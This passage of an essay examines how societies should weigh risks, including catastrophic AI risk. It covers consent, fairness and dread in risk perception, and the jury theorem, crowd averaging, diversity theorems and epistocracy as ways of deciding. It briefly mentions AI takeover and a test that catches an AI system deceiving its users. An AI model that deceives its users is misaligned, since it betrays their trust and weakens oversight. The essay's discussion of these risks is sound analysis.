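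Suppose two hazards each expose 10,000 people to a 1-in-1,000 chance of death every year, so each kills ten people a year on average. The first threatens mountaineers who know the danger and climb anyway. The second threatens people living beside a chemical plant whose owners never asked them and keep all the profits. If the government can afford to remove only one hazard, it can't choose between them by counting deaths. Someone who would protect the residents because they never agreed to the danger hasn't made a factual mistake.

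Choosing to save residents near the plant over mountaineers is harder to justify if mountaineering kills more people. Someone who would save ten residents rather than 12 climbers is giving each resident at least 1.2 times as much weight as each climber. Starr estimated that people accept about 1,000 times as much risk from activities they choose as from those imposed on them. A government that used that ratio to set its spending would save ten residents rather than 9,000 climbers. Consent can justify giving residents some extra weight, but it is hard to believe it justifies that much.

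Slovic also compares risk to a game. Games have rules, opponents and time limits, but no one feature defines them all. He treats probability, consent and fairness as three of risk's many attributes, none of them essential. This goes too far, because both coal figures were correct and values mattered only in choosing between them. A plant that couldn't hurt anyone also wouldn't be risky, however unfairly its owners behaved. It is clearer to use "risk" for the chance and size of a harm, and to ask separately whether people should have to bear it.

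Still, the definition can have legal consequences. In the mid-1990s, members of the US Congress introduced bills that would have required risk assessments to justify major new regulations. If those assessments counted only deaths, regulators would have had trouble defending a rule on the grounds that people hadn't consented to the danger.

### What people want the government to spend money on

Friedman's survey of 100 risks, *Priorities for Preventive Action*, also asked Americans which ones the federal government should spend more to reduce. Terrorism ranked third, although respondents placed it only 51st for deaths, near bicycle accidents and tornadoes. They considered it the second most unfair to its victims, after child abuse, and the second most important for the government to prevent, after nuclear war.

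Across all 100 risks, perceived unfairness predicted spending priorities nearly four times as strongly as perceived harm did. The link with harm was weak enough that it could be due to chance.

But the survey doesn't show that the priorities are wise. Friedman acknowledges that people may use fairness to justify policies they support for other reasons. He also didn't ask how many lives the money would save. Someone who puts terrorism ahead of diabetes might reconsider if she learned that the same sum would prevent one death from terrorism or 500 from diabetes.

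Nuclear war ranked first for government responsibility but only 21st for spending. People might similarly think preventing an AI catastrophe is the government's job without wanting it to spend much on the problem.

### The lives that fear can cost

In the early 1990s, Stephen Breyer, who later joined the US Supreme Court, described what he saw as a vicious circle in which the public misperceives a risk, Congress overreacts, and regulators make cautious assumptions that lead them to spend heavily on negligible dangers. He proposed a small group of civil servants, with experience in health agencies, Congress and the White House budget office, to make safety rules more consistent.

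Slovic, who disagrees with Breyer's solution, reports that most of the Environmental Protection Agency's budget in this period went to hazardous waste, mainly because the public considered it the most serious environmental threat. Suppose $100 million spent on waste sites prevents one death, while the same amount spent on radon in homes would prevent 50. Choosing the waste sites means 49 more people die. Those people may never have heard of radon, in which case they didn't consent to the danger either.

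Breyer's critics can answer that companies wrong people by exposing them to toxic waste, whereas radon occurs naturally, and that a government should stop wrongs first. But that distinction has to justify losing 49 lives here, and many people who prefer cleaning up waste sites have never faced the comparison.

Sunstein's 2005 book *Laws of Fear* extends the case against acting on public fears by criticizing the precautionary principle. In its strong form, the principle requires governments to restrict an activity unless someone has shown that it is safe. Sunstein argues that restrictions create risks too, so the principle would also forbid the restrictions. It seems to give clear advice only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, someone who worries about AI but doesn't consider the medicines it might produce will think a ban is obviously cautious.

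Sunstein wants experts to weigh costs against benefits, but that method also depends on values. A review of his earlier book *Risk and Reason* argues that cost-benefit analysis is necessary but not sufficient, because policies must also respect ethical and legal limits. Economists commonly value safety by asking what people would pay for it, and poor people can't pay as much as rich people. In *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, Linnerooth-Buyer (1993) notes that many people therefore think spending on health and safety shouldn't depend on the wealth of those it protects.

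### The exchange of 2006

*Laws of Fear* led to an exchange in the *Harvard Law Review*. In their review, Kahan and colleagues call Sunstein's view of the public the "irrational weigher" model, in which people try to compare costs and benefits but do it badly. They propose a "cultural evaluator" model instead, in which people judge a technology partly by whether it fits their idea of a good society.

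Researchers who study cultural cognition usually place people's values on two scales, one from individualist to communitarian and the other from hierarchical to egalitarian. Individualists who admire private enterprise tend to doubt claims that industry seriously harms the environment, while egalitarians who blame industry for inequality find those claims easier to believe.

In several surveys, Kahan and other researchers found that these values predicted beliefs about risk more strongly than race, gender, income or political views did. In one of their experiments, people read the same information about nanotechnology, which engineers materials at a tiny scale. Those inclined to doubt environmental dangers concluded that its benefits would outweigh its risks, while those inclined to believe in them concluded the opposite. In another experiment, people were more likely to consider a scientist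 an expert when the scientist took the position common among people with their values.

Ignorance doesn't explain the pattern well, because people with different values disagreed more about climate change when they understood science better. But cultural values may matter less than Kahan thinks, since Sjöberg, among others, argues that they explain only a small part of the variation in how people see risks.

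Kahan and colleagues conclude that handing decisions to experts removes factual mistakes but also separates the law from the public's views of what society should be like. Sunstein replies in *Misfearing* (2006) that cultural cognition is itself a product of bounded rationality, meaning the limits on reasoning that lead people to rely on shortcuts. For instance, people pick up beliefs about danger from those around them, so different groups end up with different beliefs. He accepts that officials shouldn't ignore people's values, but thinks "it is hardly undemocratic for them to ignore people's errors of fact".

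Kahan and Slovic (2006) respond in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk* that cultural worldviews also affect experts' assessments, and that democrats can't simply dismiss public perceptions as failures of reasoning. Ten years later, in *Is cultural cognition an instance of "bounded rationality"?*, Kahan acknowledges that Sunstein's explanation of cultural cognition had become the orthodox view among decision researchers.

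The nanotechnology experiment supports Sunstein on questions of fact. If two people read the same information and reach opposite conclusions about how dangerous a material is, they can't both be right. Their conclusions are still factual beliefs, even if their values led them there.

But Kahan and Slovic have a point that officials should engage with people's objections, because otherwise they won't learn whether those objections rest on factual errors or on values. Suppose a woman opposes a reactor because she thinks it will probably melt down. If an engineer convinces her that a meltdown is very unlikely and she drops her objection, her problem was a factual error. If she still objects because nobody asked the town, correcting her estimate hasn't addressed her objection.

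Kahan and colleagues also offer what they consider the best defense of Sunstein's proposal, which is that arguing about costs and benefits may spare a divided country a fight over whose vision of society the law should endorse. This is a real advantage, but a smaller one for the many risks that don't divide people politically. *Sources of Ordinary Science Knowledge—and Ignorance* uses a 2014 survey of 1,800 Americans to contrast risks that split liberals and conservatives with those that don't. Fear of extinction from AI was not a partisan issue in 2023, but it has since become more partisan.

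### Which concerns survive reflection

If a concern is a value, it should at least stay the same when the wording changes. In a study Slovic describes, people imagined having lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. 18% chose radiation when they read the chances of surviving each treatment, and 44% did when the same figures were presented as chances of dying. The wording affected doctors just as much. Someone whose choice depends on the wording probably hasn't yet decided what matters to her.

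The qualities people rate in risk surveys can be moral reasons, signs that a danger is poorly understood, or feelings that fade on reflection, and many are a mixture of these.

Lack of consent matters morally because people need a better justification for endangering others than for endangering themselves. But it can't rule out every imposed risk. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk without asking them, and a society that required everyone's agreement would have to ban cars. Consent also comes in degrees. A miner who takes a dangerous job because there is no other work in town accepts the risk less freely than a mountaineer does.

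Unfairness is also a moral reason to object to a risk, and perhaps the clearest one. Slovic asks whether a polluted site is worse if its neighborhood already has several other hazardous facilities. A person can know exactly how many illnesses the site will cause and still think the other facilities make it worse. But making a risk fairer doesn't necessarily make it smaller. If the site's owners moved nearby, the risk would be shared more fairly, but slightly more people would be in danger.

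Lack of control can mean that the person at risk has no control, or that nobody does. Drivers may feel safer than airline passengers because they hold the wheel, but this feeling does little to protect them from other drivers. Whether *anyone* can stop an accident once it starts affects how many people it will kill, so a careful estimate of expected deaths should already include it. Adding extra weight for this kind of lack of control would count the same harm twice.

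Unfamiliarity is at most a sign of uncertainty. Scientists may understand a technology well even if it is new to a voter, so her unfamiliarity with it is weak evidence about its dangers. If it is new to scientists too, their estimates are less reliable. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't always favor the familiar option. An example from Linnerooth-Buyer helps show this. Two drugs work equally well. The first gives 1 in 1,000 patients cancer each year. The second has a 90% chance of being harmless and a 10% chance of giving 1 in 100 patients cancer each year. If 1,000 people take either drug for a year, the expected number of cancers is one.

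Now suppose doctors can tell after one year whether the second drug is dangerous, and will switch to the first if it is. Over ten years, the first drug causes an expected ten cancers. Starting with the second causes only 1.9:

1 + 9 × (0.10 × 1) = 1.9

The uncertain drug is better because doctors can learn from a bad result and change the treatment. Novelty is therefore a much stronger reason for caution when the first mistake may be permanent. When mistakes are reversible, novelty mainly supports trying the new thing on a small scale and watching closely.

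Dread is the hardest quality to classify. Kahan (2008) contrasts the theory that fear is a crude substitute for thinking with the theory that it expresses a judgment about what matters. Each can be true of some fears. Someone who dreads a slow death from cancer more than a sudden one is responding to a real difference in suffering. A count of deaths would leave out that difference, as well as the years of anxiety among people who never get ill.

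Other fears depend on resemblance. Slovic and colleagues report that Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky suggested people may fear nuclear power partly because it reminds them of nuclear war. After someone poisoned bottles of Tylenol, people also seemed to fear other over-the-counter medicines, but not foods that would have been just as easy to poison. Most people would probably abandon that distinction once someone pointed it out. The same goes for a fear of AI based on its resemblance to a film villain.

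### A thousand deaths at once

People often say that a disaster is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Linnerooth-Buyer tests this idea with three risks to a group of 1,000 people. In each case, every person has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying within a year, so the expected number of deaths is one.

| Risk | How it works | Chance that nobody dies | Chance that everybody dies |
|---|---|---|---|
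| A | Each person separately has a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying | 37% | practically zero |
| B | A 1-in-10 chance that each person then has a 1-in-100 chance of dying | 90% | practically zero |
| C | A 1-in-1,000 chance that all 1,000 people die together | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Linnerooth-Buyer distinguishes two concerns that could lead someone to want to eliminate C first. One is an aversion to large numbers of deaths. The other is an aversion to a shared fate, where a single event determines what happens to everyone and no individual has much influence over it.

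The first concern faces a serious moral objection, because it seems to make a life worth more if it ends alongside many others. For example, some analysts measured an accident's social impact as N^a, where N is the number of deaths. With a = 1.5, an accident that kills 1,000 people counts as much as about 31,600 separate deaths. Linnerooth-Buyer quotes Lichtenstein and colleagues, who argued in 1988 that officials have a moral duty to save as many lives as possible.

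An official who followed this formula would prevent that accident rather than 30,000 separate deaths, a choice that seems hard to justify to the 30,000 families.

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (1984), Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argue against using any formula based only on the number of deaths. They distinguish the grief and hardship of victims' families from an accident's effects on the wider society, and recommend working out those wider effects directly, including what the accident reveals about future danger. For instance, if a disaster would kill every doctor in a region, planners should also count the patients who would then die without treatment, which gives the disaster more weight for a reason people can check.

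An aversion to a shared fate is easier to defend when the danger is also imposed or unfair, as it often is. By itself, it is a matter of taste, and some people might reasonably prefer C because it offers by far the best chance that nobody will lose a friend or relative that year. In Friedman's survey, potential for disaster was not clearly linked to spending priorities once he accounted for fairness, responsibility and the other ratings. Some of the public's apparent aversion to disasters may therefore be an objection to how they come about.

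So 1,000 deaths at once are worse than 1,000 separate deaths only if they do additional harm, as the death of everyone at once clearly would. Nearly all of the 8 billion people alive today will die within about 110 years even without a catastrophe, but their children and institutions will outlast them. An event that killed everyone this year would take decades of life from most of them and leave no one to succeed them. A person can give no extra weight to 1,000 deaths for happening at once and still think extinction is far worse than the same number of deaths spread over a century.

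### A risk that nobody can decline

Catastrophic AI risk raises the concerns that best pass this test. The developers of a dangerous system would impose the risk on everyone, including people in countries without AI companies, who have no influence over the governments that regulate the developers. Children couldn't consent, and nobody could opt out by refusing to use the product. If the catastrophe were extinction, nobody would be left to learn from the mistake or receive compensation.

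People accept some risk of death in return for money, as when they take dangerous jobs. Suppose everyone would accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for $1,000. Developers would then owe the world's 8 billion people $8 trillion. The technology might be worth more than that to the public, through better medicine and cheaper goods, but only people who receive those benefits would be compensated. Whether the risk is acceptable therefore depends partly on who gains from AI.

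Individual consent can't settle the matter either. A man with an incurable disease might gladly accept a 1% risk of extinction for a good chance of a cure, while his healthy neighbor might refuse. They can't both have their way, because the system would endanger both of them. If the neighbor prevails, the man may die waiting for a treatment, even though he never agreed to the delay. Many people think endangering someone is worse than withholding a possible cure, but others disagree, and risk assessors have no special authority to decide between them.

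These are good reasons for a voter to refuse a risk even if the expected benefits are larger. But almost every activity has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe. To be consistent, she needs at least a rough idea of what probability of catastrophe is too high, and she should apply it to other technologies as well as AI.

Suppose a member of the public decides that no company may impose more than a 1-in-10,000 chance of human extinction without the public's agreement. If the evidence shows that a system's risk is 1 in a million, she has no grounds under this rule to object to it, even if she believes the risk is 5%. Her sense of justice may be excellent, but she has overestimated the risk.

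She also wouldn't have to choose between the 3% and 0.38% estimates from the 2022 tournament, because both exceed her limit. A voter willing to accept a 1% risk would have to decide which group was right.

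## Theories of majority rule and rule by the knowledgeable

An electorate may choose well even if individual voters can't tell which experts are right, because a group can be more accurate than its members. Supporters of epistemic democracy argue that democratic procedures deserve respect partly for this reason. Supporters of epistocracy think most voters know too little for the electorate to choose well, and would give more power to people who know more.

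### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting large groups comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, who published it in 1785. His jury theorem rests on three assumptions:

- A group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one of them is correct.
- Every voter has the same chance of choosing correctly, and that chance is above 50%.
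- Voters' errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

Condorcet proved that under these conditions, a group's chance of being right rises with its size and approaches 100%.

Suppose three voters each have a 55% chance of being right. The majority is right if all three are, or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways:

0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45 ≈ 0.575

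For any odd number of voters n, each with a chance p of being right, the general formula adds up the chances of every possible correct majority:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people from n.

| Number of voters | Each right 45% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 55% of the time |
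|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 51% | 55% |
| 101 | 16% | 58% | 84% |
| 1,001 | under 0.1% | 74% | 99.9% |
| 10,001 | practically zero | 98% | practically 100% |

If 101 voters are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. But if each is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right 16% of the time, and a national electorate would almost always be wrong.

The philosopher David Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, defends democracy but doubts that the theorem helps. Many political choices involve more than two options, and the two that reach the ballot may not include the best one. For example, voters might be asked only whether to pause AI development when slowing it would be better. Estlund also doubts that voters do better than a coin flip, because people whose systematic views are bad can be wrong nearly all the time. In a racist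 society, for instance, most voters could get most questions about race wrong.

### Whether lay voters beat a coin flip

Nobody can measure how often voters would be right about AI catastrophes. A group can be less accurate than experts and still be right more than half the time, so the public's poor forecasts of AI progress don't show that voters would usually be wrong.

Romaniega (2021), in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, asked how likely the theorem's conclusion is before we have any evidence about voters. He gave each voter a random chance of being right, without favoring competence or incompetence, and the conclusion almost never held. A defender of democracy who relies on the theorem therefore needs evidence that voters are competent, though the result doesn't show that real voters are incompetent.

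A ballot's design could also move voters from one side of 50% to the other. For example, the two survey methods that gave median estimates of 2% and 1 in 30 million for the chance of extinction from AI could produce opposite majorities on a ban, one of which would have to be wrong.

Condorcet's theorem also requires one option to be correct. That is a reasonable assumption when the question is whether a reactor will melt down, but less clearly so when the question is whether to accept a known risk for cheaper power, since people can agree on the facts and weigh them differently. Some philosophers think such questions have right answers too. If they don't, the theorem doesn't apply, though a majority vote can still be a fair way to decide.

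### One news source for everyone

Secret ballots stop people from copying each other's votes, but they don't make errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that votes also have common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts or a misleading witness. If 101 voters all follow one newspaper that is right 55% of the time, the majority is right 55% of the time, no more often than a single voter.

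A weaker common influence also does damage. Suppose news coverage of AI is sound 75% of the time. When it is sound, each voter has a 60% chance of being right, and when it is misleading, each has a 40% chance. Each voter's overall accuracy is the same as before:

0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.55

But a majority of 101 voters is now right about 74% of the time instead of 84%, and a majority of 10 million is right only 75% of the time. Adding voters makes the result follow the news coverage more closely, even when the coverage is wrong.

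Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a version of the jury theorem for voters who share evidence. Larger groups still do better than smaller ones, as long as circumstances help voters more often than they mislead them. But even a very large group can be wrong, because it is only as reliable as the evidence its members share. For advanced AI, most of that evidence comes from a small number of companies, researchers and journalists.

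Members of a citizens' assembly hear the same witnesses, which makes their errors more alike, but they also hear from more sources than each would have found alone. Whether the shared testimony improves their judgment depends heavily on who chooses the witnesses. If the organizers invite only people from one side, a larger assembly won't correct the errors that members share.

Some defenders of democracy argue that most voters don't need to know anything, provided their mistakes cancel out, which political theorists call the miracle of aggregation. Suppose 200 of 10,000 voters know the right answer and the rest choose at random between two options. The random votes split almost evenly, so the right answer wins about 98% of the time. But if the uninformed voters lean the wrong way by 52% to 48%, the majority is right only about 3% of the time. A widespread tendency to ignore the size of disasters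 could easily cause a lean that large.

### Averaging people's guesses

A government could also ask people for estimates and average them. The social scientist Scott Page made a simple identity about such averages famous:

crowd's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of the guesses

Suppose three people guess 2, 4 and 12 when the truth is 3. Their average guess is 6, so the crowd's squared error is 9. Their individual squared errors are 1, 1 and 81, which average 27.67. The spread is the average squared distance of the guesses from 6, which is (16 + 4 + 36) ÷ 3 = 18.67.

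27.67 − 18.67 = 9

The spread can't be negative, so the crowd's squared error is never larger than the average of the individuals' squared errors. This is true of any crowd, however foolish, but most members can still be closer to the truth than the crowd is, as two of these three people were.

If a shared mistake adds 10 to every guess, the guesses become 12, 14 and 22. The spread is still 18.67, because it measures only how much the guesses differ from one another. But the crowd's average rises to 16, and its squared error rises from 9 to 169. Averaging partly cancels errors that point in different directions, but it doesn't reduce an error that everyone makes.

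Page's identity also doesn't mean that more disagreement leads to better answers. If the third person had guessed 18 instead of 12, the spread would rise to 50.67, but the crowd's squared error would also rise, from 9 to 25. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, criticizes Landemore for writing that extra diversity reduces a group's error as much as extra ability does. Landemore's claim would follow only if the guesses could spread out without changing the individual errors, which they usually can't.

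### Forecasts that are wildly wrong

Averages can fail for another reason. If you keep drawing random numbers between 0 and 1, their average soon settles near 0.5. If you instead divide 1 by each number and average the results, the average never settles, because occasionally a number like 0.0001 adds 10,000 to the total. Statisticians say such data have fat tails, meaning that extreme values occur often enough to dominate the average.

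Real forecasts can behave the same way. In *Wisdom or Madness*, the mathematician Roger Cooke (2025) examined 10,189 forecasts by members of 40 expert panels about quantities with known true values, and measured each error relative to the true value. The average error didn't stabilize as he included more forecasts, because larger errors kept appearing. *Fat Tails in Human Judgment* found fat tails in more than 169,000 estimates.

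In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) uses simulations to show that averages of fat-tailed forecasts may never converge. He concludes that adding experts or making the panel more diverse makes such an average worse.

He still thinks groups can be useful. Experts can give a range of possible values with probabilities instead of a single best guess, and analysts can combine those ranges. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi had tested this earlier on 49 panels in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (2021). Averaging the experts' best guesses gave a mean error of about 1,472 times the true value, probably because of a few enormous misses. Combining their ranges reduced the error to 3.8 times the true value, and giving more weight to experts who had done well on test questions reduced it to 2.2 times.

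Probabilities can't exceed 100%, which limits how much one extreme estimate can distort an average, but the average can still mislead when the true risk is small. If 99 people put a risk at one in a million and one person says 10%, the average is about 0.1%, or 1,000 times what nearly everyone said. The median avoids this problem, which may help explain why medians did well in the forecasting tournament. An ordinary yes-or-no vote avoids it too, because someone certain of doom and someone slightly worried each get one vote.

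### Diverse problem solvers

Landemore's case for democracy relies more on discussion than on counting votes. In her 2012 book *Democratic Reason*, she argues that groups solve problems better when their members think about them in different ways. Nobody knows in advance which problems a country will face or whose way of thinking will help, so the simplest way to get enough variety is to include everyone. Where that is impractical, she favors choosing representatives by lot. Her proposal for an assembly on AI follows naturally from this view.

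She draws on a theorem that Page published with the economist Lu Hong in 2004 and later summarized as "diversity trumps ability". They imagine people looking for the best solution to a problem. Each person can improve some proposals but gets stuck on others. The best individuals may all get stuck on the same proposal, while someone in a varied group can always suggest an improvement.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that Hong and Page's result is almost trivial. They assume that the best problem solver sometimes fails, that the whole pool working together always succeeds, and that several copies of one person do no better than that person alone.

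Thompson illustrates this with six problem solvers, one for each side of a die. Each of 50 rolls adds a copy of the matching solver to the first group. This group almost certainly contains all six solvers, so by assumption it always succeeds. The second group consists of the 50 best solvers from 10,000 rolls. These are almost certainly 50 copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The "random" group does better because it contains everyone, including the best solver. The result gives an employer, or a country, very little guidance on whether to choose varied people over able ones.

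Hong and Page also ran a computer simulation in which a group of ten randomly chosen search methods beat a group of the ten best. Thompson reproduced that result but also tested groups with the greatest possible diversity, as Hong and Page defined it. These did worse than a typical random group, so diversity doesn't seem to explain the random groups' success.

Romaniega adds that the theorem assumes nobody makes a proposal worse and every disagreement can be resolved by someone. He built a similar model that drops both assumptions, and in it the abler group beats the more diverse one. He argues that the conclusion therefore depends on which assumptions the mathematician chooses, and he doesn't claim that his own model describes society either.

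Landemore's idea is plausible even without the theorem. A nurse may notice a danger in a hospital's AI system that its designers missed. But the idea works only if the group can recognize a better answer when someone proposes one. If an engineer suggests a test that catches an AI system deceiving its users, others can run it, but they have no similar way to check an argument that the risk of extinction is 5% rather than 1%. An assembly is therefore more likely to improve safety rules than to estimate the risk of extinction correctly.

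### Learning from mistakes

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks both Condorcet's theorem and Hong and Page's leave out something important. In *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2006), she follows the philosopher John Dewey in treating democracy as a continuing experiment. People with different experiences discuss a problem, try a policy and see what happens. The government then learns what went wrong from elections, protests and a free press. One of her examples is community forestry in South Asia, where groups that excluded women lost the knowledge of people who used the forest every day.

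Anderson's account requires voters to notice harm, be free to complain about it, and be willing to change their minds. This standard is much easier to meet than one that requires most voters to be right the first time, and it suits many problems with AI, such as a system that unfairly rejects people's loan applications.

Her approach doesn't suit extinction, because nobody would be left to learn from it. It could still help if smaller accidents come first and people treat them as warnings, so a country that wanted to rely on it would have good reason to make companies report accidents promptly.

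### Brennan's case for epistocracy

Adding voters can make a group's decisions more or less accurate, depending on how well informed those voters are. Suppose one person is right 90% of the time. Adding two independent voters who are each right 80% of the time raises the majority's accuracy to about 93%. If they are each right only 60% of the time, accuracy falls to about 79%.

The philosopher Jason Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, bases his argument on justice as well as accuracy. He asks readers to imagine a jury that convicts someone without listening to the evidence. Enforcing that verdict would be wrong even if the defendant happened to be guilty. Brennan thinks that when a government imposes any important decision by force, citizens likewise have a right to have competent people make it in a competent way.

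He argues that elections regularly violate this right. A single vote hardly ever changes the result, so people have little reason to spend time becoming informed. This problem is less serious in a small assembly, where one member has about an 8% chance of casting the deciding vote if each of the other 100 members is equally likely to vote either way.

Brennan's principle concerns how people decide rather than whether they turn out to be right, so it is easier to apply to unprecedented risks. We can see whether someone examined the evidence even when we can't know the answer. But the principle may not favor experts as much as he expects. An assembly member who spends weeks weighing testimony could meet his standard, while a famous engineer who dismisses the danger without reading about it would not. Brennan is writing about political power, but his reasoning also applies to a company that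 endangers millions of people after a careless safety review.

In that article he mainly discusses a test that people would have to pass before voting. His 2016 book *Against Democracy* considers a wider range of arrangements, including these:

| Arrangement | How it works | Difficulty with a vote on AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted vote | Only people who pass a test can vote | The authors of the test decide which knowledge counts |
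| Weighted vote | Everyone can vote, but better-informed people get extra votes | Extra votes go to people who may share the same errors |
| Expert veto | Everyone can vote, but a council of people who pass a hard exam can block new laws | The council may be able to block only safety rules |
| Adjusted vote | Everyone votes and takes a quiz, and statisticians estimate how the public would have voted if well informed | The quiz can't ask about facts that nobody knows |

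The effect of the council's veto depends on what companies may do without a new law. If they may build whatever they like until a law stops them, the council can only protect them from restrictions. If they need a law to give them permission, the council can stop a dangerous project that voters would have allowed.

An adjusted vote has the advantage of counting everyone's background and preferences, but the adjustment can count people's earlier attitudes as an effect of knowledge. Suppose well-informed people support a ban more often than uninformed people of the same age, income and education. Statisticians would take that as a sign that learning more makes people favor a ban, and adjust the result. But people who know a lot about AI often chose to learn about it because they already liked or feared it, so the difference in support may come from those attitudes.

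### Finding the knowledgeable

All these arrangements need a way to tell who knows enough. Brennan concedes that a test would exclude some competent voters. For example, Sally knows nothing about the candidates, but she knows that her well-informed sister has good judgment, so she votes the way her sister does. Sally may vote well, but she would fail the test. A voter who follows a reliable AI evaluator would be in the same position.

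The choice of test questions would also be hard to defend. Most AI experts in Field's survey knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, a central idea in arguments about AI takeover, so requiring knowledge of it would exclude many people who build AI systems. Testing people on how to build those systems would instead exclude many who have studied the arguments for catastrophe. Even a basic numeracy test might exclude too many people, since many college-educated people can't turn 1 in 1,000 into a percentage.

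Cooke's method offers a better answer than exams do. Experts on his panels answer some questions from their own fields whose answers the researchers know or will soon learn, and the better an expert does on these, the more their other answers count. An AI panel could use forecasts for the next few months as its test questions. Such questions can identify people who understand current AI and know the limits of their knowledge, but in the 2022 tournament, performance on them did not show whose estimates of extinction risk to trust.

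Even a well-chosen panel of experts may share blind spots. Cooke points out that the experts tend to have similar training, read the same literature and often know one another. In his data, their errors were moderately correlated. Experts who agreed with the rest of their panel tended to be the better judges when the panel as a whole judged its own uncertainty well, but the worse ones when it did so badly. So agreement among experts doesn't show that they are right.

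Suppose 11 experts are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 92% of the time. But suppose they share training that is a good guide in 75% of cases and a bad guide in the rest. Each expert is right 90% of the time when the training is a good guide and 10% of the time when it is a bad one. Each is still right 70% of the time overall, but the majority is right only 75% of the time. That majority does no better than the majority of the 10 million voters who relied on the same news coverage, although each voter was right only 55% of the time.

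In both groups, nearly all the remaining error comes from what the members share. AI experts may also share a career interest in the technology or, among safety researchers, an earlier belief that it is dangerous. Choosing people from several fields and employers would probably reduce this error more than choosing people with slightly higher test scores.

### Expertise and authority

Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but he denies that this gives them a right to rule. He calls inferring such a right from greater knowledge the expert/boss fallacy, and replies to the would-be ruler, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but can't perform it without the patient's consent.

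In his view, a government may use force only if it can justify its authority to everyone with a reasonable point of view, which excludes views such as the belief that one race should rule others. Reasonable people can agree that some voters are incompetent but disagree about which ones, so he thinks no test of voter competence could meet this standard.

He also suspects that a well-educated group could have hidden biases that outweigh its extra knowledge, which is known as the demographic objection. The people who pass a test on AI, for example, might be more likely than others to have secure jobs and money invested in technology companies. They could answer every technical question correctly and still underestimate how badly an economic collapse would hurt everyone else.

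Brennan answers the first objection by claiming only that incompetent people shouldn't have power over others, not that experts should rule. He therefore doesn't need to identify the wisest citizens, but the objection still applies. If half the electorate loses the vote, the other half makes the laws for everyone, and those excluded can still ask why the people who passed the test should have power over them.

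In his second reply, Brennan accepts that restricted voting may be unjust because reasonable people could reject any particular test. But he thinks universal voting is worse because it exposes innocent people to incompetent decisions, and that restricted voting would probably produce better results. On the demographic objection, he argues in *Against Democracy* that people mostly vote for what they think is good for the country, not for themselves, and that uninformed votes do little to help the disadvantaged people who cast them. This may answer the concern about selfish bias, but Estlund's objection also covers biases that people don't know they have, which good intentions don't remove.

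*Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's authority has to make up for other people's unreliability without creating a similar problem. This is a useful test for AI risk. A patient who can't diagnose herself can often tell who is a qualified doctor, but a voter who can't estimate the risk of extinction from AI may be just as unable to tell whose estimate to trust. If she picks an expert at random, obeying that expert doesn't make her more reliable.

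Estlund's defense of democracy sets a lower standard than Condorcet's. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict people should normally respect even when it is wrong, because the process is reasonably good at finding the truth. In his view, democracy has to do better than chance and better than any other system that all reasonable people could accept. He admits that an electorate of mostly selfish, uninformed voters wouldn't meet this standard.

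Estlund thinks the most important test of a government is whether it avoids disasters such as famine, war and genocide. Democracies have some experience with these, but their success at preventing famines is weak evidence that they could prevent an AI takeover. His argument also works best within one country. If American voters approved an AI system that might kill everyone, people in Kenya could reasonably object that they had no say in the decision.

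### Dividing the work

The philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a division of labor. Citizens choose a society's aims and decide how to trade them off, while politicians, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. On this view, voters need to understand what they value well enough to set a limit on risk, and they need some way of knowing whether the experts are respecting it, but they don't need to know how likely an AI takeover is.

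This second requirement is harder to meet. In a 2011 article on public trust in science, Anderson argued that ordinary people can often judge which scientists to believe by checking their qualifications, their honesty and whether other experts agree with them. Her main example was climate change, on which experts broadly agree. On AI, well-qualified people who seem honest still disagree. Voters can use Anderson's method to reject a crank or a dishonest company, but not to determine which risk estimate, 3% or 0.38%, is closer to the truth.

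Voters can, however, decide what should happen when experts disagree. Suppose they set the limit at a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction, and eight of 12 independent evaluators think a system is below it. One rule would let the company go ahead because most evaluators approve. Another would require at least 11 to approve, which would prevent more disasters but delay more useful systems. Choosing between these rules is a value judgment, like choosing how sensitive an alarm should be, and voters can make it without knowing which evaluators are right.
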